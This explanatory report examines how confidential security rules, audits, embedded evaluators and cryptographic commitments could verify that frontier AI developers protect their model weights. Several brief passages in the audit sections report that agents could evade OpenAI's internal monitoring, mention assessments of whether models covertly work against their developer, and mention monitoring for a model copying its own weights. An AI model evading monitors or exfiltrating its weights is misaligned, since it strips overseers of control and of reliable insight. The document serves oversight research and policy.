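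A developer might never repair a flaw that is kept secret, and secrecy would then mostly protect the developer from criticism. Security researchers address this by giving suppliers a deadline, often 90 days, before they publish a flaw. A security regulator could set deadlines too, but publishing an unrepaired route to model weights could endanger many people besides the developer. It would be safer for the regulator to publish how many serious flaws remained unrepaired after their deadlines and fine the developer until it repaired them.

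## How do other industries enforce security rules while keeping details confidential?

Several US industries have to meet security rules without showing attackers how they do it. In most, anyone can read the rules, but only inspectors and a few others see how a company complies. The industries differ more on whether the public learns which companies failed to comply.

For their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared eight such regimes (they count seven in the text) and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The table shows who can see the requirement, plan, evidence and verdict in four of the regimes.

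| | Requirement | Plan | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | Public | The merchant and any on-site assessor | The merchant's bank | The bank, and the public if the merchant advertises it |
| Chemical plants (CFATS, until 2023) | Public | Government and people with a "need to know" | Same as the plan | Same as the plan |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP) | Public | The company and its auditors | The company, its auditors and regulators | Regulators only, since 2020 |
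| Nuclear plants | Public, except for details of the expected attackers | The regulator and vetted people with a "need to know" | Same as the plan, though some may become public after repairs | Violations and penalties are public, without sensitive details |

### Four ways of dividing the information

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies run their own security regime through a council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how a merchant proves its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments, and how the bank proves its own to the card companies. Every merchant completes a questionnaire and passes a quarterly automated scan. Merchants may also need an on-site audit, but generally only if they process more than a million transactions a year. A merchant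 that doesn't submit its reports can lose its account, so the bank can enforce the standard without publishing anything.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site choose its methods. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. Because sites chose their own methods, the government had to review each site's plan. The payment card rules are more specific, so assessors can check more of them with questionnaires and scans.

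For the electric grid, the industry body NERC enforces ten public, federally approved Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC used to publish notices of cybersecurity penalties with the companies' names removed. In January 2019 it published a $10 million penalty against an unnamed utility for 127 violations, and within days E&E News reported that the utility was Duke Energy. In 2020, staff at NERC and the federal regulator decided to stop publishing even the redacted notices, because attackers might use them.

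The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more open about verdicts, posting violations and penalties on its website and naming the companies. But it keeps part of the requirement secret. A public regulation describes in general terms the attack that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand, and a restricted document gives the attackers' detailed characteristics. Keeping those details secret stops an attacker from bringing just enough people or weapons to exceed what the plant has prepared for. However, outsiders can't judge whether the government requires plants to prepare for a strong enough attack.

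This kind of secrecy would achieve little for an AI standard based on SL3, since RAND and the EU have already published how many people and how much money the attacker it is meant to stop has. It might make more sense for a standard meant to protect against foreign intelligence services, if the government based the details on classified knowledge of what those services can do.

### How the law protects a submitted plan

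Chemical and nuclear companies submit plans that would be very useful to a terrorist, so US law protects these documents under their own categories. A company doesn't have to prove that each document is a trade secret.

For chemical plants, the protected category is Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) defines this category to include vulnerability assessments, site security plans, inspection records and the letters in which the government approves a plan. The table lists the verdict as restricted because those approval letters are protected. Nobody can obtain the protected information through a freedom-of-information request, but the government can redact it and release the rest of a document.

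People can see the information only if they need it for particular work, such as carrying out security measures at a plant or advising on the legal requirements. The government can require a background check and a confidentiality agreement. Recipients must keep papers in a safe or similar container, mark every page and destroy their copies when they no longer need them. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to a civil penalty.

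The rule also restricts what courts can disclose. When the government enforces the chemical standards in court, it can ask the judge to let it replace protected text with a summary or with a statement admitting what the text would tend to prove. The judge reads the original in private and must decide whether the substitute gives the defendant enough to prepare a defence. In other lawsuits, nobody can see the protected information unless the Secretary of Homeland Security allows it. A person who sued a chemical company after a theft might therefore never see its security plan.

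Giving AI developers the same protection could weaken liability suits, which some people may prefer to mandatory standards. A legislature could avoid this by letting judges in those suits also read the plan privately and approve a summary for the victim's lawyers.

Nuclear companies' plans come under a stricter category called Safeguards Information. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires most people to have an FBI criminal history check, evidence that they are trustworthy and a need to know before they can see it. They may process it only on computers not connected to a network open to unauthorised people, unless the NRC approves another system. Unauthorised disclosure can bring criminal as well as civil penalties.

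Some of the nuclear industry's confidentiality protections end when they are no longer useful. Schedules for shipping radioactive material stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series. Inspection reports must not reveal a defect until the plant has corrected it. Officials then consider whether publishing a description would endanger other plants with similar security systems.

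An AI regulator could adopt the same test for failed audits. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in the software that controls access to its model weights, but two rivals still use the unfixed version. The regulator could tell the rivals privately and publish the finding once they have updated or a deadline has passed.

Because of the Monsanto ruling, a law that gave AI developers this kind of protection would need to state from the start when the protection ends.

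### What happened when checks were weak

When outsiders can't see the evidence, they have to rely more on whoever does the checking. Military contracting, health care and card payments all had weak checks at some point, and many companies didn't comply with the rules.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Between March 2015 and June 2018, contractors reported 248 cyber incidents, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more but could evaluate the contracts of only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) from NDIA, a defence industry association.

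The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists deficiencies at nine contractors in basic security measures such as multifactor login, strong passwords and fixing known vulnerabilities. This sample is too small to estimate how common these problems were across the industry. But the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used the required controls, Inside Defense reported, so they had little chance of discovering the problems without an audit.

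The department then slowly began to require compliance checks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) reports that a 2020 rule made contracting officers verify compliance, but only for contracts the department awarded or extended after November 30 of that year. Under a later programme, many contractors need an outside assessment to remain eligible for future contracts.

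The public version of the 2019 audit describes what went wrong but calls the companies Contractors A to J, to protect their identities and proprietary information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) goes further by combining results from several audits and from the office's support for fraud investigations, so other contractors can learn from the mistakes without knowing who made them.

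Health care had a similar experience. In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records, the US health department relied mainly on self-assessments and audited organisations only after a complaint or breach. Mitch and colleagues report that when the department began auditing a sample of organisations without such a trigger, it found widespread noncompliance, with many lacking basic safeguards for electronic records.

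### Scanners that certified a faulty shop

The payment card industry already used outside checks, and Rahaman and colleagues tested how good those checks were. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. The industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, at list prices from under $250 to $2,995 a year. The card industry's council had approved four of the six companies.

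After each company's first scan, the researchers fixed only what the company required for a pass and ordered another scan. They could then count the flaws that remained when the shop got its certificate.

| Scanning company | Approved? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | Yes | 17 | 18 |
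| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified the shop while it still sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Every scanner detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have been an automatic fail under the council's guidelines, but four of them still passed the shop.

The researchers also wrote a lighter scanner that would not disrupt working websites and ran it on 1,203 sites that took card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This evidence is weaker than the test shop's, because the researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that most of the sites had passed a scan. Some banks may also have failed to examine their merchants' reports.

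Confidentiality may have helped poor scanning companies stay in business. Rahaman and colleagues withheld the companies' names because some of them forbid customers to publish test results, so the study can't help merchants choose a better scanner or banks decide which certificates to distrust. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by testing its assessors on deliberately flawed systems and publishing their scores. The scores would reveal nothing about any developer because the regulator would have built the systems itself.

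Even a good scanner would have missed six of the 35 flaws, because they concerned how the shop stored card details and passwords internally, which nobody could check from outside. Many of the controls that protect model weights are also internal.

### Problems with government-led regimes

Government regulators have more power than an industry council, but they often lack the staff to use it. The US health department enforces HIPAA, which covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the department's investigative staff fell by 30% while complaints and breaches rose sharply. At one point it had only 60 investigators, which is more than 16,000 organisations per investigator. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found that its HIPAA audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

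Delays can undermine a regime even when its standards are good. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, could not keep up with applications, so some agencies used services it had not authorised.

The chemical standards (CFATS), whose cybersecurity guidance was already out of date, lost their legal force when Congress let their authority expire on July 28, 2023. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, says in *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* that the government could no longer inspect plants or make them follow their own security plans, and could only encourage them to continue.

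After the regime ended, CISA still had the plans it had collected from companies, and the secrets in them were still worth stealing. In *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Information Collection 1670-0015*, the agency promises to keep protecting them under a more general legal duty. A law for AI developers should specify what happens to the files if the law expires, for example by requiring the regulator to return or destroy them within a year.

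Standards written by industry can also be weak. A government review found that the electric grid's rules did not fully cover the best practices recommended by a leading standards body.

### RAND's four designs for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these experiences to design three compliance regimes for AI developers and a fourth, looser option. They based the ratings in the table on judgment rather than measurement.

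| Design | Who takes part | Who checks | What the public learns | Security | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standard | Every developer above set levels of training compute | Federal inspectors and penetration testers | Anonymised trends, and the names of firms that fail to comply | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models agencies use | Accredited assessors and a federal office | Nothing specified | Medium | Medium |
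| Industry certificate | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Which models have a certificate, and which firms fell short | Medium-low | Low to medium |
| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that want help | Government testers, by agreement | Nothing specified | Low | Low |

Under the mandatory standard, Congress would give a federal AI institute the power to set and enforce rules. Developers would register their models and report the computing power used in training. Those with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against attacks by states, meeting both specific controls and broader outcomes at roughly SL3 and SL4. Those with models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations would need only the specific controls and a yearly audit. Developers of smaller models would certify their own compliance.

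All developers would report significant security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and send quarterly reports on lesser incidents and how quickly they detect intrusions. Teams from the National Security Agency or CISA would try to break into the most important developers' systems. The institute would publish an annual report on common weaknesses without naming any developer. Staff could report violations confidentially.

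A developer with a serious weakness might get 30 days to fix it. If it didn't fix it in time, penalties for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. The institute could also publish the developer's name and stop it from training or releasing a frontier model.

These fines are much larger than California's, but the study also suggests capping them, perhaps at 2% of annual revenue. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. In the earlier worked example, spending enough on security to protect everyone left the firm $209 million worse off, so even the maximum fine would be slightly too small to change its decision. A halt to training probably would change it, because the firm could fall behind its competitors.

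**Authorisation for federal use.** A developer would need authorisation before US agencies could use its models. The White House could set this up through purchasing rules, without waiting for Congress. The required security level (SL) would depend on how agencies used the model. Handling routine personnel data might require SL1 to SL3, and handling top-secret intelligence might require SL5. An accredited assessor would test the developer's security, and the authorisation would last about two years.

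This would fill a gap in the present system. Agencies can use some frontier models through approved cloud services even though the developer does not have to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems where it builds the model. But a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up its federal business, so the government can't make them too demanding.

Under an industry certification scheme, a consortium of developers would write the standard, hire outside auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings. Developers know their own systems best and may take the rules more seriously if they helped write them, but they would also have a reason to write easy ones. The consortium's main penalties would be withdrawing a certificate and announcing the withdrawal, which would do little to a firm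 whose customers don't ask for one.

Under voluntary cooperation, the government would share intelligence, help write technical standards, test developers' defences and vet their staff. Government testers can use classified knowledge to imitate foreign spies, and their tests can run longer. CISA once spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. Mitch and colleagues expect some developers to worry about exposing intellectual property or inviting more regulation. They suggest starting with exercises in which testers work openly with the developer's security team. Staff shortages could limit how many tests the government can offer.

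The vetting proposal could also protect the government's own secrets. A developer would submit the names of people applying for sensitive jobs, and the government would check them against its databases and return only a pass or fail, so the developer would learn nothing about the government's sources. A similar check under CFATS identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical plants. However, a person who failed because of an outdated record might lose a job without learning why, so the scheme would need a way to appeal.

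Mitch and colleagues recommend choosing among the four approaches based on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become. They lacked the public data to rank existing regimes by results, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their claim that self-attestation is not enough is better supported, since the defence and health audits both found problems that companies' own assessments had not revealed.

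Data is lacking partly because rules that hide inspection results from attackers also hide them from researchers who might compare regimes. A new AI regulator could let a few vetted researchers study its records and publish only statistical findings, though they would have very few companies to compare.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier developers are easier to supervise in some ways because there are few of them. A regulator with 60 inspectors and ten developers could assign six to each, whereas the health department could never visit most of the organisations it oversees. The AI regulator could also tailor requirements to each developer and discuss them in person.

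AI developers are much harder to keep anonymous. "Contractor C" could be any of thousands of companies, but readers may recognise an AI developer from a single detail, as reporters recognised the utility Duke Energy. If an annual report mentioned an intrusion through human resources software in October 2026, people in the industry would think of Anthropic.

Simple statistics can also reveal a lot. If a regulator reports that five of six developers lack a particular control, the one that has it learns that all its rivals lack it. An attacker who picks one of the six at random has a five-in-six chance of finding the weakness. The regulator could delay the report until the developers have fixed the problem, combine several years of results, or leave out figures that expose too much, but each of these would make the report less useful to customers and legislators.

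A rival that read a chemical plant's security plan would learn about fences, guards and locks but little about making chemicals, whereas an AI developer's plan might reveal the size of its next model or how its researchers work. The rules protecting chemical and nuclear plans are meant mainly to keep information from attackers. A need-to-know rule would not stop an official who had learned a developer's methods from taking a job with its rival, so an AI version of these rules would also need to restrict such moves.

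Finally, AI changes faster than chemical plants or power grids, so RAND's compute tiers would weaken unless the thresholds were updated. If better training methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. An equally dangerous model would then fall into the middle tier, which carries no duty to defend against states. Under RAND's design, the institute's five-member board sets the thresholds and could lower them without a new law, but it would have to do so regularly.

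## Can outside auditors check a developer's security without spreading its secrets?

An outside auditor can check most of the controls that protect model weights without seeing the weights or taking much information off the developer's premises. It is harder to make sure the auditor examines the right systems, and to give people who can't see the evidence good reason to trust the result. Developers gave outsiders unusually deep access in late 2026, but the published plans mostly concern how models behave, not whether a thief could steal them.

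### A confidential audit, step by step

A careful auditor might take the following steps to check whether two people approved every export of model weights from January to June.

| Step | What the auditor learns | What leaves the building | What limits misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | Which systems hold weights | The contract, with code names for unreleased models | Confidentiality terms, vetting, limits on working for rivals |
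| Access on site | How the network and approval system work | Nothing | A reading room with the developer's own computers |
| Sampling records | Who exported what, and when | A count of exports that broke the rule | Masked names and destinations |
| Staff interviews | Shortcuts and exceptions | Notes without names | A check of the notes for secrets |
| Penetration test | Working routes to the weights | Nothing | Written limits and a decoy target |
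| Private report | How the weaknesses fit together | Ideally nothing | The board and regulator read it on site |
| Public statement | Nothing new | The scope, dates, verdict and gaps | The developer can ask for redactions |

As with certificates, what an audit can find depends largely on its agreed scope. The scope should include the controls themselves as well as the policies behind them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written policies for handling incidents but left known flaws unpatched before its 2017 breach.

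Developers normally vet auditors before work starts. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff sent to its offices and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Vetting helps keep out spies, but a developer could also use it to reject auditors it expects to be tough. The contract could require the developer to give written reasons for each refusal.

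A standard could also ban auditors from working for a developer's rivals. Banning whole organisations would be hard to sustain, because the few with the right expertise work with several developers. METR, for example, studied AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Keeping only individual auditors off rival projects for a year or two would leave more people available.

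Gomez and colleagues suggest clean rooms, time limits and monitored sessions for on-site audits. These measures stop an auditor from copying a network diagram but not from remembering it. Auditors should also stay away from research code that the audit doesn't require, because some training methods are short enough to remember. But monitoring lets the developer see which records the auditors open, so the developer may work out what they suspect.

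The auditor, not the developer, should choose which records to sample. In the earlier example of five faulty exports among 1,000, the auditor would have to examine about 450 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A program that checks the whole log on the developer's computers reveals less, because it can ignore names and destinations and list only the exports that broke the rule.

Records may not show that a team shares a login or that an engineer approves requests without reading them, but co-workers often know. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX programme, which found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. Auditors therefore need to choose whom they interview and speak to them without a manager present.

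A penetration test gives the auditor a working route to the weights, the most dangerous thing an auditor can learn. Testers can prove the route works without copying the weights if the developer puts a harmless decoy file beside the weights for them to reach. Written limits on targets and methods would reduce the risk of a dispute like the one between Anthropic and Cathedral. Testers should report any serious flaw the day they find it.

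The private report collects all the weaknesses in one document, so a thief might want it more than any single record. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have to give the AI Office outside security reviews only as far as existing confidentiality agreements permit, so their audit contracts should expressly allow the office to see the report.

A short public statement can give customers a good deal of information while revealing very little to attackers. It might report that more than 99% of exports from the listed systems had two approvals, and that the auditor retested the system in August after the developer fixed the cause of the exceptions.

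### How much does the auditor need to see?

Gomez and colleagues sort audit evidence into four kinds, roughly in order of sensitivity. Structural information, such as organisation charts, would show who is responsible for the export rule. Procedural information would show how the approval system should work, and operational information, such as interviews and incident records, would show whether staff follow it. Technical information includes logs and system settings. An auditor who sees only charts and procedures can judge whether the design is sensible but not whether it works.

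Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence, from limited assurance, which is weaker. If a developer withholds technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. They count model weights as technical information, and an auditor testing what a model can do may well need to run it. But checking protection against theft requires only the logs and settings around the weights, so the developer doesn't have to give the auditor access to the weights themselves, its most valuable file.

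*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, while AAL-4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The scale would help customers distinguish a pass based on policy documents from one based on months of access. It would complement RAND's security levels by describing how confident anyone can be that a firm has reached the level it claims.

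The risk of leaks also depends on who does the audit. Many large companies have an internal audit team that reports to the board and checks other departments' work. At an AI developer, such a team could see sensitive records without taking them outside the firm's existing security, but outsiders might doubt its independence. Hiring an outside firm to do the whole audit looks more independent, but it either requires the most sharing or leaves the auditors with too little evidence.

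Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit run the work and bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive records can stay with the head of audit, while the specialists use checklists and confirmed answers. METR used a similar method in 2025 to review an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, relying mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions. Less leaks because the outsiders see less, but this also leaves them with little protection against false answers. The method seems better for routine checks than for settling whether a developer is telling the truth.

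Security findings should stay valid longer than the results of model tests, which a new jailbreak can overturn. Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the baseline and suggest extra six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or major change. Automated checks could run all the time, but they would need a constant supply of sensitive data, which the developer would also have to protect.

### Whom developers let in during late 2026

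Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. The company also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

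OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four outside assessors. It described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's account with the assessors' accounts.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
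| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); later, its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; public results only for released models |

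None of these four assessments covers protection against theft by people. Neither does METR's November report on Anthropic, which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The closest overlap is monitoring, because a system that detects a model copying its own weights protects against one kind of insider. In October 2026 METR reported that agents could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, though it has since started. Two researchers with deep access found these gaps in three weeks, which suggests similar access could make a security audit worthwhile.

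*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper, recommends that embedded assessors also examine the security controls and permissions of a developer's internal agents. Even with that addition, the assessments would not cover hackers or human spies. Stan reports that six companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31. Those auditors could cover these threats, but only if the companies include theft in the audits' scope.

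OpenAI's assessors also have less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

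The restriction on interviews would especially harm a security audit, because an engineer who knows about a dangerous shortcut may not want managers to know who reported it. Withholding Slack messages is easier to defend, because they could reveal many algorithmic secrets unrelated to the audit, and a developer could instead let auditors search them for specific subjects, such as requests to bypass an approval.

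### When the firm picks the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, clear criteria, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from these changes.

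The argument has merit anyway, because an accredited auditor risks its accreditation by passing a careless client. The evidence from payment card scanners is mixed. The approved scanners left fewer flaws in place than the others, but they still certified the faulty test shop.

Nonprofit evaluators reduce their conflicts of interest by refusing fees from the developers they assess. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although the company supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. An unpaid evaluator may still have a reason to please the developer if it wants to be invited back.

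Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the leading standard for independent evaluators, does little about this incentive. The standard's employment check also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

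Personal ties matter too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. OpenAI and Goodfire may have an even closer relationship. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

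OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help with the problem of job offers, but the developer still chooses which auditors to invite. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors from an accredited list and paying them from a levy on developers. An auditor would then not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. Developers could still object on specific grounds, such as an auditor's recent work for a rival.

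### Auditors as targets

Spies who can't break into a developer may target its auditor instead. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal code names such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation see that model's outputs. It also warns staff about smaller leaks, such as sensitive meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms.

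In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March a researcher ran an application whose login check failed, and an attacker used it to steal a key for public models. Over three weeks the attacker spent credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free. In May other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, a flaw in a public website could have exposed some sensitive model data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

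METR's internal barriers limited the first incident because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. They were less effective in the second incident because someone had accidentally put sensitive data in a database meant for ordinary results. If an auditor leaves logs, diagrams and the private report on the developer's computers, a breach of the auditor's systems would expose much less. If the auditor needs to keep such material, a minimum standard should require the auditor's security to be as strong as the developer's.

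### The shortage of auditors

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. Few people can do this work, and demand will rise as more developers hire auditors, but security audits can draw on a larger pool than tests of model behaviour. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary computing and cybersecurity audit skills transfer well to access controls, logging and incident response. A general auditor could check the export log, and a specialist could assess unusual chips or the risk that a model would steal its own weights.

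Desai likewise thinks audits need both technical evaluators and people trained in assurance. In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that repeatable tests matter as well as access and expertise. If a second team can repeat a test, a regulator can find out which auditors are careless.

### What redactions can hide

An accurate report can still give readers the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed it. METR, which had read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders learned of the difference only because an evaluator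 had seen both versions.

In November, METR published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, so its right to redact was far from narrow. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

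A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions, and on December 4 Anthropic refused to give it the full report or the missing information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A redacted security audit could be just as hard to verify if it included the conclusion that the weights were well protected but omitted a long list of exceptions.

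The best available approach is to let auditors describe the effect of each redaction. METR had the right to do this in its pilot at four companies. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it could assure readers that, apart from the omissions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly tries to flag conclusions that depend on private evidence. That evidence included five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

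Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so, which is one of the permissions the paper calls "meta-transparency" rights.

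These rights let readers know that information is missing but not what it is, so somebody else should read the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that the nonprofit has enough staff and access to oversee the company properly. A regulator with its own experts would be a more convincing choice.

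### Government inspectors or private auditors?

Inspectors with legal powers can demand records, arrive unannounced and write a harsh report without losing future access. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust them than an auditor chosen by the developer. But the developer may trust them less, fearing that officials would use what they saw in a prosecution or pass it to an intelligence agency. A contract with a private auditor can forbid using the information for anything except the audit.

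Neither government auditors nor private ones are clearly more skilled. Intelligence agencies know more about how foreign spies operate, but civilian regulators often lack staff, as the US health department did when it enforced its rules on medical records. Private firms can usually pay specialists more and hire them sooner.

It is also hard to tell whether government or private auditors pose the greater risk of leaks. US officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, while a private auditor who talks carelessly may face only a claim for breach of contract. But one breach of a government regulator could expose every developer's security plan. Private auditors would spread the plans among several organisations, though some of these might be easier to break into. Accidents can happen at both kinds of auditor. OpenAI reported incidents in July 2026 during cybersecurity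 tests of its models at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Irregular, a private company.

A regulator could assign the detailed work to private auditors but keep the right to read their full reports on the developer's premises. Its inspectors would repeat a few tests without warning and settle disputes over redactions. Officials would then need to see raw evidence only occasionally, and an auditor who ignored a serious weakness would run a real risk of being caught.

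## Can cryptography or hardware prove compliance without revealing the secret?

Cryptography can prove that a developer's records comply with a rule without revealing them, and protected chips can prove which software processed them. A developer would then have to trust fewer outsiders with its secrets. Inspectors would still have to check whether the records are complete and whether anyone has a second copy of the model weights, because neither tool can prove those things.

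### Fixing a record without showing it

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore use a hash to commit to a document that it keeps to itself:

1. The developer adds a long random number to the document and hashes the two together.
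2. It sends the hash to the regulator, who learns nothing about the document from it.
3. If a dispute arises, the developer shows the document and the random number. The regulator hashes them again and checks that the result matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a regulator with the hash of a one-word answer could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which matched.

Suppose a developer commits to its list of security exceptions on January 1 and suffers a theft in March. It can't then produce a shorter list and claim it was the January list. Until there is a dispute, the regulator holds only the 32-byte commitment, which would be worthless to a spy who broke into the regulator's systems.

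A simple commitment is less useful for a log, because the developer would have to show the whole log to prove one line. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. The developer hashes each entry with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. The root commits the developer to the entire log. To open one entry, the developer shows it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root.

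### Sampling a million log entries

Suppose a developer's systems record 1,048,576 occasions on which somebody accessed model weights, and the standard requires two approvals for each. That number is 2²⁰, so the tree has 20 levels. An auditor could check the log in four steps:

1. The developer sends the root.
2. The auditor picks 459 entries at random.
3. For each one, the developer sends the entry, its random number and 20 neighbouring hashes.
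4. The auditor recomputes the root and checks that two different people approved the access.

The 20 hashes for each entry take 640 bytes, at 32 bytes per hash, so the hashes for all 459 entries come to less than 300 kilobytes. The auditor sees about 0.04% of the log.

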